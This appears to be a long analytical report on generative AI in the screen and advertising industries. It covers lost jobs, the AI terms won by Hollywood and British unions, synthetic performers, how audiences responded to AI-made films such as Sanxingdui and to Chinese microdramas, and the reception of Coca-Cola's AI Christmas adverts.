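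Dana and the missing writer have four grievances between them: lost work, lower pay for the work that remains, loss of control over quality, and loss of credit. Money can fully settle only the complaint about pay. It could also replace the missing writer's income, if anyone could identify that writer, but it couldn't replace the experience that leads to the next job. Consent settles the complaint about control if Dana can refuse the ending, but it does little for her pay, because a writer who needs the job will agree to the lower fee. Neither money nor consent settles the complaint about credit. Producers will look at Dana's credits when they next hire, so she needs a rule about who counts as the writer.

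### Why Hollywood has fewer jobs

American television writers lost a lot of work before AI could have caused much of the loss. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. Strikes stopped work for part of that period, and studios were already ordering fewer series after spending heavily in a race to build streaming services. ChatGPT was less than a year old when the season began. In explaining its 2026 contract to members, the WGA blames the shortage of jobs on an "industry contraction", which it does not attribute to AI.

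Studios have also moved filming to places with generous tax credits, such as Britain and Canada, a trend known as runaway production. The American directors' union says its latest contract includes a promise from studio heads to lobby for a federal tax incentive (DGA, 2026). The union evidently regards runaway production as a serious threat in its own right.

These causes should affect employment in different ways. If studios commission less, drivers and carpenters lose work along with writers and artists. If production moves abroad, jobs fall in Los Angeles but rise in London or Vancouver. If AI replaces people, each production should employ fewer of them for the tasks AI does well. Suppose 600 series employ ten artists each. Studios then cut the number of series to 500, and AI cuts each team to nine, so the number of jobs falls from 6,000 to 4,500. Even without AI, the cut in series would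 have eliminated 1,000 of those 1,500 jobs.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied about 1.4 million jobs posted on a freelance website between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators became available, posts for image-creation work fell by 17 per cent relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do. The study measured actual demand, which makes it stronger evidence than a forecast. But most of these posts were for small commissions, not jobs on films. The comparison group also included video and audio services, which generative models could hardly perform at the time, so anyone repeating the study today would need a different comparison group.

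### Forecasts and workers' own reports

Larger figures for film and television mostly come from forecasts. At the end of 2023, the consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives for organisations including the Animation Guild, the union for American animators. Three-quarters said AI had already helped their division to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. A third expected it to displace 3D modellers, who build objects for animation and visual effects, within three years. CVL estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 US entertainment jobs in that time. This estimate includes jobs whose tasks would only change, and it is based on executives' expectations. The three years are now almost over, but the fall in commissioning makes the forecast hard to check.

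Workers' own reports are closer to the facts but still hard to interpret. When the Society of Authors surveyed about 800 of its British members in early 2024, 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, and an illustrator can't always tell why a client stopped calling. Voice actors seem particularly worried. In a 2022 survey published by Equity, the British actors' union, 93 per cent of audio artists saw AI as a threat to employment, compared with 65 per cent of performers overall.

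Many creative workers use AI even though they fear it. A 2024 study for two music royalty societies, GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France, surveyed about 15,000 of their members. It found that 35 per cent had used AI in their music work and 71 per cent feared that it could stop creators from earning a living. Documentary-makers also worried about its effect on labour, yet only about a quarter planned to avoid it entirely. A composer may use AI to clean up a recording and still fear that a client will use it to replace her. Some freelancers may adopt it only because their competitors have, so their use is not good evidence that they approve of it.

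### What the 2023 strikes won

The writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). *Written By*, the union's magazine, recalls that studios were piling more work onto fewer writers and that AI threatened to make this worse. The agreement that ended the strike restricts what a studio can do with generated text, but it gives writers some freedom:

- Generated text does not count as literary or source material, so it can't reduce a writer's credit.
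- A studio must tell a writer if the material it hands over is AI-generated, and can't use that material to justify a lower fee.
- A studio can't make a writer use AI, but a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

Showbiz411 was therefore wrong to headline its reprint of the union's summary *A.I. Banned*. Under these terms, Dana would receive the full fee and the credit but still have no final say over the ending. Her missing colleague gets more help from a clause that does not mention AI. It requires most series to employ three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes.

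The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in the same year. According to its guide for members, the agreement requires producers to give SAG-AFTRA performers at least 48 hours' notice before scanning them, or notice at the time of hiring if they are hired less than 48 hours before the scan. Producers must also get consent for a reasonably specific use of the digital replica, and ask again before using it differently or in another project. If the replica does work that the actor would otherwise have done in person, the producer must pay for the days the actor would have worked.

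### What changed in 2026

Under the new contract, which runs until May 2030, writers kept their 2023 terms and gained a right to information. If a company licenses their work to train a commercial generative model, it must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment. The contract sets no fee for training, and the clause doesn't entitle writers to payment.

Directors won more control over quality in the contract that Directors Guild of America (DGA) members ratified in June 2026. The DGA reports that the contract gives a director control over AI-generated footage, keeps a 2023 rule that a person must do directors' work, and requires employers to pay for a new training programme.

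The actors' agreement is the most detailed. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) compares several of the agreement's clauses with the earlier rules.

| Use of AI | Earlier rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a performance with a replica | No new consent needed if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | The same, but "scripted" now means a script the performer received by the last day they performed the scene |
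| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent and benefit contributions; fee open to negotiation | Consent, at least the day-performer rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a human would earn them |
| Dubbing a performance into another language | Permitted without consent | Forbidden without consent, for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Using a synthetic performer | Notify the union and bargain | Notify, bargain and show "significant additional value" |

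The agreement also confirms that a replica made from ordinary footage has the same protections as one made from a scan. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. They must have a reason for requesting a scan, but they don't have to volunteer it.

The contract's dubbing clause will let actors refuse AI dubbing from mid-2027. It is the clearest case of workers restricting a use of AI that most of YouGov's respondents accept.

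Actors have much less power over training. A producer that sells performances to an outside company to train a publicly available model must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence. This requirement does not cover a model that a studio trains for itself, and it probably doesn't cover a private model such as the one Runway set out to build for Lionsgate.

Members approved the agreement by 91.42 per cent on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it, too few to show that most actors are satisfied. The agreement lasts four years, until 30 June 2030, which is a long time for this technology. Four years before it took effect, Runway had not yet released the first publicly available video model.

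### The price of a synthetic performer

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly tax", which Fortune (2026) says was named after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. Under the tax, a producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the amount a union member would have earned for the part into a fund. Studio sources called the idea unacceptable because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

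The union accepted a test for using synthetic performers instead of a tax. Studios agreed to a principle strongly favouring human performances, and a producer who wants a synthetic performer in a human role must show that it adds significant value compared with both a human performance and a digital replica of an actor. If a producer argues that a fall is too dangerous to film, for example, the union can ask why a replica of a paid actor could not take it. If the two sides fail to agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages an actor would have received. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month.

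The agreement does not define "significant additional value". According to RedShark News, Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty will deter studios, and union leaders expect the rule to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. They may be right, since a month's delay on a large production could cost more than hiring an actor. But an arbitrator could set a low standard, which producers would then know how to meet.

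The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves a gap, because it covers only characters not voiced by a human. If a studio generated a leading man's face and body but hired an actor to speak his lines, the character would apparently fall outside the definition, although the actor who lost the on-screen part would have much the same complaint as one replaced by a synthetic performer.

Advertisers already pay something like the Tilly tax. Under the 2025 US commercials contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer in an advert with at least one human on-camera principal must pay 1.5 session fees for the synthetic performer, plus benefit contributions and, where applicable, the usual fees for holding and reusing the advert. These terms come from an April 2025 client alert by the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for the advertisers. If a human's session fee is $800 and contributions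 are 23.5 per cent, the producer pays $988 for the human and $1,482 for the synthetic performer, before any fees for reuse.

The union says these provisions remove the economic advantages of using synthetic performers. That is true if only fees are counted, but an advertiser who doesn't need a studio, a make-up artist or a hotel room for the actor may easily save more than the extra $494. The contract also covers only producers who have agreed to it. Payments go to the performer concerned or to the union's pension and health fund, according to Davis+Gilbert's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). When no identifiable performer is involved, the fund can help members generally, but the actor who would have got the part receives no fee.

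The same contract forbids using performers' data to train AI without their consent. Film and television actors did not win this protection a year later. Michigan Public (2025) reported that video-game performers, who had been in dispute with companies since July 2024, reached a deal in June 2025 that requires consent and payment for replicas.

### Equity's ballot

In Britain, Equity negotiates with Pact, the trade body for film and television producers. In December 2025 Equity asked its members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better protection from AI. According to IBC, 75.1 per cent of the 7,732 eligible performers voted, and 99.6 per cent of those voters said yes, so about three in four eligible members were prepared to refuse. The ballot was only indicative, and Equity would have needed a formal one before members could legally take industrial action.

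Screen Daily reported that a Pact spokesperson replied that most productions don't scan their casts. A refusal to be scanned would therefore not have affected most shoots, but productions with many effects do use scans, and delaying those productions is expensive. In an open letter, performers complained that productions had scanned thousands of them without informed consent. Both statements could be true, since a few productions with large casts could account for many scans.

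The ballot seems to have had some effect. Pact soon improved its offer, and Equity kept up the pressure by threatening a formal ballot, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Equity could then cite the American actors' agreement, which its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, called "a clear global minimum standard", as Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* reports.

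In November 2026 Equity and Pact announced a three-year offer. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relays details from *The Guardian*:

- Producers must pay for using a replica and get the performer's permission for each project.
- Only people with a legitimate business need may have access to replicas.
- Producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent.
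- The offer contains no explicit protection against using performances to train AI.

Equity had called AI training "a red line" in the open letter published in Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*. Yet it recommended the offer, which also raises minimum fees by 24 per cent for the biggest films and 9 per cent for television. Fleming called the offer's AI terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). That claim is hard to accept because American advertising contracts already require consent for training. Voting closed on 30 November. If members accept the offer, it will apply from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

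### Filmmakers who use AI

These agreements do not bind most people who make videos on their own, and some of them see AI as a way into an industry that had no room for them. At an event covered by TheWrap (Seitz, 2026, *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*), the actor and director David Bianchi described one of his company's AI-generated clips, which lasts three minutes and 38 seconds. It took a team of four more than 200 hours and 1,200 renders, and the credits for the AI tools cost about $2,500. Bianchi estimated that filming it conventionally would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million.

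The team therefore put about 55 minutes of work into each finished second, which supports Bianchi's complaint that people wrongly think AI filmmaking is easy. His figures also support the unions' fears. At $50 an hour, wages would add about $10,000, and the clip would still cost less than 1 per cent of the cheaper filmed version. Much of the difference would otherwise have gone to actors, crew and suppliers.

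Whether anyone lost that money depends on whether the clip would have been filmed without AI. A studio that had $1.5 million to spend and generated the clip instead took work from a crew. If a small company could never have raised the money, no crew lost work, and the project gave work to four people. The unions' value test for synthetic performers is the same in both cases, but it mainly affects large companies, which are the most likely to have had the money.

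### Hank Green and his audience

Online creators have no studio to shield them from their audience. In August 2026 Hank Green, a popular science educator on YouTube, used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. Because the phrase is common in chatbot replies, fans suspected him of reading an AI-generated script. He denied it but admitted using AI in his research, according to *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026). The backlash was so strong that he posted a long response on Reddit within days, and other creators began to reconsider their own use of AI.

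Green's case counts against the idea that audiences mind AI only when it appears on screen. Viewers don't see research, and surveys suggest that people tolerate AI more in preparation than in finished work. But Green's viewers come to him for his own knowledge and judgement, so they may regard his research as part of the performance. Most film viewers have no such relationship with whoever researched the script. The fans' suspicion also began with doubts about whether the work was Green's own and whether he had been open about it, rather than with a researcher losing a job. An angry reaction online doesn't show how many people stopped watching.

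### Whether audiences act on concern for workers

In August 2023, Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans sympathised more with the striking television and film writers than with the studios, and 67 per cent sympathised more with the actors. But sympathy alone did not keep people away from cinemas. In July, crowds had filled them for *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, which opened a week after the actors' strike began. The unions had not asked for a boycott, and people might have joined one.

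YouGov's film survey suggests that concern for workers affects what people tell pollsters, but the label experiments did not examine whether it affects what they watch. Researchers could test this by offering viewers the same AI-assisted film with one of two descriptions, saying either that the studio kept its whole crew or that it dismissed half of them, and counting how many in each group paid to watch.

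Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) studied a similar choice among coffee shoppers. In 26 American supermarkets, they put either a Fair Trade label, which promises growers better terms, or a placebo label on the same coffees. Sales were almost 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label. But when they raised the price of the cheaper labelled coffee by 9 per cent, its sales fell by 30 per cent as buyers switched to unlabelled alternatives. Some people act on concern for workers, but many stop when it costs them a little more.

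Film viewers may find it harder than coffee shoppers to act on the same concern. A shopper can choose a similar coffee from the same shelf, but a viewer can't choose a version of a particular film that employed more people. An AI label is also less informative than a Fair Trade label, because it would look the same on Bianchi's clip, which may not have put anyone out of work, and on a studio film that used AI to replace its cast.

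## How film and television have used AI, and how audiences responded

People who object to AI can hurt a studio by not watching its releases, or by making it fear that they won't. Films and series released since 2022 give some idea of how often each happens. Some used AI to adjust the pronunciation of a few vowels, while others used it to generate every frame.

### Accents, still pictures and title sequences

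Small uses of AI have caused arguments but no obvious loss of audience. The makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's software to automate rotoscoping, the tracing of people in footage so that artists can change what surrounds them. As Hannan notes in *AI & the Film Industry* (2026), the film largely escaped criticism, perhaps because it came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. It grossed more than $140 million and won seven Oscars. The software did not generate anything that viewers saw, so they might not have minded even if they had known about it.

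*The Brutalist* got more attention when its editor, Dávid Jancsó, revealed during its awards campaign that software from Respeecher had used his own Hungarian speech to correct the accents of Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. Some people argued that this undermined the performances. Oscar voters still gave the film three awards in March 2025, including best actor for Brody. *Emilia Pérez*, which used the same company's software to extend an actress's vocal range, won two. The voters work in film, so the awards show what professionals tolerate. *The Brutalist* also took in about $50 million on a budget of less than $10 million, a good result for a three-and-a-half-hour film.

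The horror film *Late Night with the Devil* is a better test of audience behaviour because the complaints began before it opened. In March 2024 an early viewer wrote on the film site Letterboxd that it contained AI images, and others called for a boycott. The directors confirmed that they had used AI for three still images, which appear briefly between scenes. The film took about $2.8 million in its first American weekend, a record for its distributor, IFC Films.

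Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* used AI for its title sequence, and its director explained the choice when the series began in June 2023. Artists objected, and the effects company that made the sequence replied that AI had not taken any artist's job. The research company Samba TV estimated that 994,000 US households watched the first episode within five days. That was a weak start for a Marvel series, but the title sequence is unlikely to be the reason, since viewers see it only after choosing the programme and can skip it.

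None of these figures rules out a small loss. If a boycott had kept away 6 per cent of the potential audience for *Late Night with the Devil*, it would have cost the film about $180,000 in its opening weekend, which is too little to detect given the normal uncertainty about how a horror film will sell.

Netflix released *The Eternaut* in April 2025 but did not reveal until July that AI had generated a scene of a collapsing building. Whether or not it meant to, Netflix avoided the risk of viewers objecting, because most people who had watched by then did not know about the AI scene.

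### Suspicion and admission

Viewers sometimes object to AI use that nobody has confirmed. Before the comedy *Stop! That! Train!* opened, an early reviewer said that some shots looked AI-generated and pointed out that the credits listed a company called Acme AI for visual effects. Other people called for a boycott. Hannan reports that the director, Adam Shankman, denied that AI had "conceived" any of the shots and said that people had made all of them. The first statement doesn't rule out AI use, because a person can conceive a shot and then use AI to produce part of it. Loynds (2026), in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*, treats the use of AI in *Stop! That! Train!* as a fact, but the evidence supports only a suspicion.

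Ben Affleck has admitted using AI in *Animals*, the crime thriller that Netflix released on 9 October 2026, but has not said where. Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, quotes him as saying that he used it "for lots of things", which he hesitated to identify because films are meant to "foster the illusion of reality". People mocked the film online, according to Loynds, but streaming services count people who watch a film to laugh at its flaws as viewers, just as they count fans.

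A month later, audiences at early screenings of David Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* reacted more strongly. *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) collects the complaints. The filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso said he walked out "completely gutted" by some of the most blatant AI he had seen in a studio film. He listed faces that changed during a scene, impossible physics, garbled fine lines, and generated signs, fire and traffic. In the trailer, two people on a wagon seem to hold the reins of horses that are behind them.

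Nobody involved has confirmed which shots of *Cliff Booth* AI produced. Bloomberg reported in March that Fincher was using post-production tools from InterPositive, an AI company founded by Affleck. Fincher has also used generative AI to restore his earlier film *Se7en*, and he defended the technology in a *Los Angeles Times* interview published as the complaints spread. Tomasso knows more about film technique than the volunteers in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, who often mistook real clips for AI. But Fincher's films have always contained many conventional digital alterations, which can also go wrong.

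The case suggests that viewers may notice AI repairs that were meant to be invisible. YouGov's respondents mostly accepted AI visual effects, but they were presumably imagining good ones. Viewers who notice a changing face may be objecting to poor workmanship as much as to AI, and would probably object less if Fincher's tools had worked better.

### *Critterz* and *Sanxingdui*

The animated film *Critterz* was supposed to show that AI could generate most of a family film. Landymore reports in *OpenAI's Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles* that it missed its planned debut at Cannes in May 2026 because OpenAI had closed Sora, the tool the filmmakers relied on. They were then looking for another AI company to work with and hoped to release the film in early 2027. OpenAI says it neither finances nor produces the film, although one of its creative strategists is a co-producer.

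The other producer, James Richardson, estimated that 15 people could make the film in nine months, compared with 300 people in three years by ordinary methods, or about 11 person-years of work instead of 900. His estimate did not allow for a supplier withdrawing the main tool. Because that withdrawal caused the delay, the delay is not evidence of audience attitudes. The producers claimed that distributors and streaming services were enthusiastic.

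The Chinese company Bona Film Group opened *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, an AI-generated science-fiction film, on 23 October 2026 and promoted it as the first of its kind. 紫牛新闻's *5天票房130.4万，首部"龙标"AI院线长片票房遇冷* (2026) mentions an animated film, *团圆令*, that came out in February and could also claim to be first. Viewers knew that *Sanxingdui* was AI-generated, so it is a fair test of whether people will pay for such a film. All its characters are synthetic performers, which is the use of AI that Americans tell pollsters they like least.

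The first AI film approved for Chinese cinemas still took a great deal of human work. Caixin Global's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China's First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reports that people directed the creative work and that the authorities classed the film as animation. 荔枝新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reports that the team generated more than 1.2 million images, about 200 for each second of the finished film.

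### What *Sanxingdui* cost and earned

Reports of the budget differ. Bona put it at more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), according to AFP's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026), but Chen (2026) gives "tens of millions of yuan" in *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*. The confusion probably comes from the phrase 千万元级 in Chinese reports, which means "on the scale of ten million yuan" but is easily mistranslated as "tens of millions".

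Bona's figure is therefore the better one, but it is a minimum. Nearly 100 people worked on the film for more than two years. If they had all worked full time, 10 million yuan would have paid each only 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) a year, with nothing left for computing. Either many of them worked on it briefly or the figure omits some of Bona's costs.

The filmmakers say a conventional version would have cost 800 to 900 million yuan. 叶橙子 (2026) puts the cost at 300 million or more in *看完首部AI院线电影，我收回说《牛来》是年度烂片*. Both figures exaggerate the saving unless someone would otherwise have paid that much to film the same script.

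Ticket sales were tiny compared with any of these budgets. Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings on the first day. By the third day, the film had taken 1.152 million yuan and averaged 1.1 viewers per screening, according to 财联社's *首部AI院线电影遇冷，上映3天收获115万票房* (2026). The widely repeated figure of about $180,000, given in Lang's *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (2026), covers the first four days. The total reached 1.68 million yuan ($253,000) after 11 days, according to Lang's *China's First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (2026).

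TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) gives the latest sales figure, about 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) after three weeks. Sales had slowed so much by then that the final total is unlikely to be much higher. Bona keeps only part of this. When sales stood at 1.348 million yuan, 叶橙子 reported an estimated producers' share of 430,000 yuan. At the same rate, Bona would receive about 570,000 yuan from the three-week total, less than 6 per cent of the lowest budget figure.

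### Why so few people went

Many people presumably stayed away from *Sanxingdui* for reasons unrelated to AI. Three other Chinese works help to separate the explanations.

| Work | Made by | Price to the viewer | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanxingdui* short series | AI | Free | Short videos | Nearly 200 million views |
| *后西游记* (a sequel to *Journey to the West*) | AI | Free | Long series on prime-time television | Top of its time slot among provincial satellite channels |
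| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | AI | About 30 yuan | 100-minute film | 1.8 million yuan |
| *Niu Lai* | Two people | Cinema ticket | Animated feature | 64.29 million yuan |

*国内AI龙标电影《三星堆：未来往事》遇冷 3天票房115万* (秋白, 2026) reports that the film grew out of the short series. The 200 million views could represent far fewer people, since a view may last seconds and one person can account for dozens. Even so, a great many people were evidently willing to look at AI-generated video from the same series when it was free.

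Price therefore explains much of the audience response. 叶橙子 found that the most common complaint online was having to pay for a film when so many AI dramas are free. AFP quotes a social media user who thought *Sanxingdui* might have become legendary on a free platform. These people object less to AI than to being charged for it, and their objection could last, since each free AI drama makes AI films seem less worth paying for.

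Length alone is a weaker explanation, because the television series, which 紫牛新闻 reports was a ratings success on Hunan TV in August, is much longer than the film. But people can watch television while cooking or give up after ten minutes, whereas a cinema ticket commits them to an evening out.

Reviewers also thought *Sanxingdui* was bad. They admired its bronze trees and ceremonial scenes but complained of stiff faces, awkward speech and a fragmented plot. Such faults are easier to notice on a cinema screen than on a phone. A viewer at a free preview told AFP that she wouldn't have paid to see the film, but would pay for an AI film as good as *Avatar*.

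*Niu Lai* complicates the argument about quality. Xin Yumeng directed it and his mother, Sun Lifang, wrote it, with no other crew. People mocked its visuals as "worse than AI", according to SAYS's *Chinese Animated Movie Goes Viral After Viewers Call It "Worse Than AI"*. The mockery turned into affection, and the film eventually earned about 36 times as much as *Sanxingdui*, so crude visuals evidently don't have to keep people away. Perhaps audiences enjoyed the thought of a mother and son struggling with animation software, which would fit Dutton's view that people respond to what somebody achieved.

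But a single viral hit can't establish that. *Niu Lai* took only about 7,700 yuan in its first ten days, while *Sanxingdui* took 150 times as much in three days. Without the jokes, *Niu Lai* would have been a much bigger failure, even though it was made by humans.

The market was also weak, with Chinese box-office revenue in the first ten months of 2026 30 per cent lower than in 2025, according to TechSpot. 界面新闻's *《三星堆：未来往事》之后，AI院线电影何去何从？* (2026) reports that *Sanxingdui* had fallen to 1 per cent of screenings and 0.6 per cent of admissions after about a week. If both figures are for the same day, its average screening sold about 60 per cent as many tickets as the average across all films, which is bad but less extreme than the near-empty rooms suggest.

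The film most likely sold poorly because it was weak and viewers were charged for something they associate with free entertainment. Dislike of AI itself may have reduced sales further, but they were already so low that they had little room to fall. A good AI film at the same price would be a much better test of whether that dislike affects sales. Another possible test, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, was due in American cinemas on 4 December.

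### What microdramas show about viewing

Chinese audiences watch a lot of AI video in microdramas, serials of very short episodes made for phones. About 122,000 of the 128,000 microdramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026, or 95 per cent, were AI-generated. Ganglani, citing Caixin, reports that the share was close to zero a year earlier. But this share measures what companies make, and AI has made microdramas very cheap to produce. In *AI短剧的真相*, 舒书 (2026) reports that a good live-action serial costs about 1.5 million yuan, while an AI serial with realistic people can cost less than 200,000.

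Estimates of how much people watch AI dramas contradict each other. 凤凰网科技's *5个人里4个在看AI内容，红果员工：通吃男女老少，就是一款国民App* (2026) relays a report that users of ByteDance's free app Hongguo spent more time on AI dramas than on live-action ones in the first half of 2026. Of every five users, two watched AI dramas with realistic people, two watched 3D animation and one watched live action. Yet 新浪剧评社's *AI短剧产量占比超95%播放量却不到4%，为什么观众还是更爱真人剧？* (2026) claims that live-action dramas had 25 times as many plays as AI ones in the first quarter.

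Viewers' tastes did change between the two periods. All ten of the most popular dramas on Hongguo were live-action on 19 March, but only four were by 20 July, according to *商业秘密｜AI短剧狂潮下的"内卷"真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026). But that can't explain the whole difference. If AI had only 4 per cent of viewing in the first quarter and total viewing stayed the same, AI would have needed more than 96 per cent in the second to pass live action over the half-year. So either the two claims measure different things, such as plays on many platforms and hours on one, or one of them is wrong.

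The 25-to-1 claim looks like the weaker of the two. 虎嗅's *我们盘点了半年数据，发现22万部AI短剧，播放量破亿的不到千分之五* (2026) repeats it and adds that live-action dramas had one-fiftieth as many releases as AI dramas, but the first-quarter totals imply about one-twentieth. AI-generated short dramas had more than 200 billion views in September on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, AFP reports. Hongguo has 168 million daily users, who average 125 minutes a day on it, according to 巨潮WAVE's *红果短剧掀了所有人的桌子* (2026).

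AI microdramas have grown from a novelty into a substantial market. The research company DataEye valued it at more than 22 billion yuan for January to May, or about 4.4 billion a month. China's cinemas took about 3.2 billion a month in the first ten months of the year. The comparison is loose because free microdramas earn their money from advertisers rather than from viewers, as cinemas do.

Few AI dramas make a profit. Only 1,055 of the 221,900 released in the first half of 2026 reached 100 million plays, and more than 90 per cent failed to reach 10 million. An industry worker told 乐 and colleagues that a production company once earned 800 yuan or more per 10,000 plays but might now earn 100. At that rate, a drama that cost 200,000 yuan to make needs 20 million plays to recover that money, excluding promotion. Companies have made far more AI drama than people want to watch, and much of it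 copies the same few plots.

Live action also keeps some advantages. 舒书 reports that it retains viewers better and turns more of them into paying customers, and that Douyin has put 500 million yuan into it this year. In September China's broadcasting regulator called live-action drama the main force in high-quality production and promised it strong support. These preferences have not protected many jobs. At one production base in Hebei, 24 of the 25 film and television companies have left, and a microdrama actor who earned 3,000 yuan a day in 2025 has had hardly any work since February. AI may not be the only cause, but if fewer live-action dramas are filmed, viewers who prefer human actors will have fewer to choose from.

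### Awards, festivals and cinemas

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, allows films to use AI and said in 2025 that generative tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It has since limited the acting awards to roles that humans demonstrably performed, and it examines how a film used AI and how much of the film people created, according to Hannan. Brody's performance in *The Brutalist* would presumably still qualify, because he acted the part and the software changed only some of the sounds, but Tilly Norwood and the generated Val Kilmer could not win.

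The Academy's rules are more permissive than British opinion. Hannan cites a YouGov poll in which the largest group of respondents thought that films using AI should not be eligible for major awards. The Academy accepts AI effects but rejects AI actors, which is close to audiences' views when pollsters ask about specific uses.

Film festivals have shown both interest in AI and wariness of it. The Tribeca festival in New York scheduled a fully AI-generated film for 2026. Several AI projects were up for sale at Cannes in May, though Landymore suggests many of them were outside the official festival.

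The clearest examples of complaints stopping a film come from cinemas. In June 2024 the Prince Charles Cinema in London cancelled the premiere of *The Last Screenwriter*, a film with human actors and a script credited to ChatGPT, after about 200 people complained. In February 2026 the American chain AMC refused to join a plan to show a prize-winning AI short before other films, after protests online. Both acted before seeing whether people would buy tickets or walk out, and a few hundred complaints were enough because dropping the films cost them little.

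Chinese cinemas, by contrast, booked *Sanxingdui* widely and cut its screenings when few people came. This gave audiences a real choice and produced far better evidence of what they wanted than the London cancellation did.

### Whether studios have held back

Most large companies have not rejected AI. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Netflix would pay as much as $600 million for InterPositive, the company whose tools Fincher uses. Amazon's MGM Studios is preparing several children's programmes made entirely with AI, according to Hannan. TechRadar's *'There is nothing like human'* reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, is starting a studio to make films and television with AI, though until recently he dismissed its output as "slop". The same article describes an AI-generated trailer, *The Gifted*, that won $2.5 million towards a full-length film.

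Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese cinema at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that *Sanxingdui*'s losses would make other companies more careful. Bona still plans three more AI features. The company lost 169 million yuan in the first half of 2026, so spending 10 million yuan on another film is a small risk by comparison. Investors liked the idea more than audiences did. After Bona announced *Sanxingdui*'s release date, its shares rose by the exchange's daily limit, but they fell by about as much on the first trading day after the film opened.

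Public attitudes have affected how American filmmakers talk about AI. The Citizen reported that filmmakers are becoming more open about using it, but they seldom say which shots it was used for. Affleck says he used AI but doesn't say where, and Shankman chose his words carefully. Netflix's guidance for partners and the dislike of AI characters that NRG found among Gen Z give filmmakers further reason to keep AI in the background.

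Audience resistance could explain this pattern, but so could union contracts and the limits of the tools. The contracts restrict synthetic performers much more than AI-generated shots of traffic, and current models are better at generating fire than faces. American attitudes have probably pushed AI towards the background of films more than they have reduced its use, although nobody can count the uses that studios don't disclose.

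Hannan proposes an AI rating, alongside the existing age ratings, that would separate films that use AI to automate repetitive tasks from those that use it to generate whole sequences. The rating would help viewers who object only to some uses, and it could also help directors who have used little or no AI. At present, viewers can't easily tell an honest denial from an evasive one, and those who know that studios hide their use of AI have good reason to doubt both.

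## How advertisers have used AI, and how audiences responded

Advertising is the best source of evidence on how people behave when they come across AI-generated work. Unlike a studio releasing a film, an advertiser can run two versions of an advert at the same time, one made with AI and one without, and count the clicks on each. Research companies also show adverts to ordinary viewers, whose reactions can be very different from online comments.

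### Coca-Cola's Christmas adverts, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Coca-Cola used AI to remake "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 commercial in which a convoy of red lorries brings Christmas to a snowy town. For a few seconds, small text on screen disclosed the use of AI. According to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*, comments on YouTube were largely negative, and a popular one called the ad "the most soulless commercial possible". Coca-Cola then hid the comments.

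System1, a company that tests adverts, showed the remake to a panel of viewers without telling them about the AI. The remake scored 5.9 stars, the highest mark available. MediaPost reports that 3 per cent of the panel felt contempt, the only negative emotion System1 recorded, and that two people said the advert looked AI-generated.

Coca-Cola tried again in 2025 with two "AI-driven reimaginations" of its 1995 commercial, released alongside a separate film about a busy mother, according to its *History of Coca‑Cola*. TechRadar's *Coca-Cola faces backlash again for missing the spirit of the holidays* (2025) found the pictures better than the year before, with fewer uncanny humans, but still found the advert cold. Creative Bloq's *Coca-Cola's AI ad just ruined Christmas... again* called it a mess that damaged the brand. The viewer panel again disagreed with the critics. System1's *AI or No AI,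 Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reports another 5.9 stars and only a few comments criticising the AI, with most viewers talking about Christmas and the animals.

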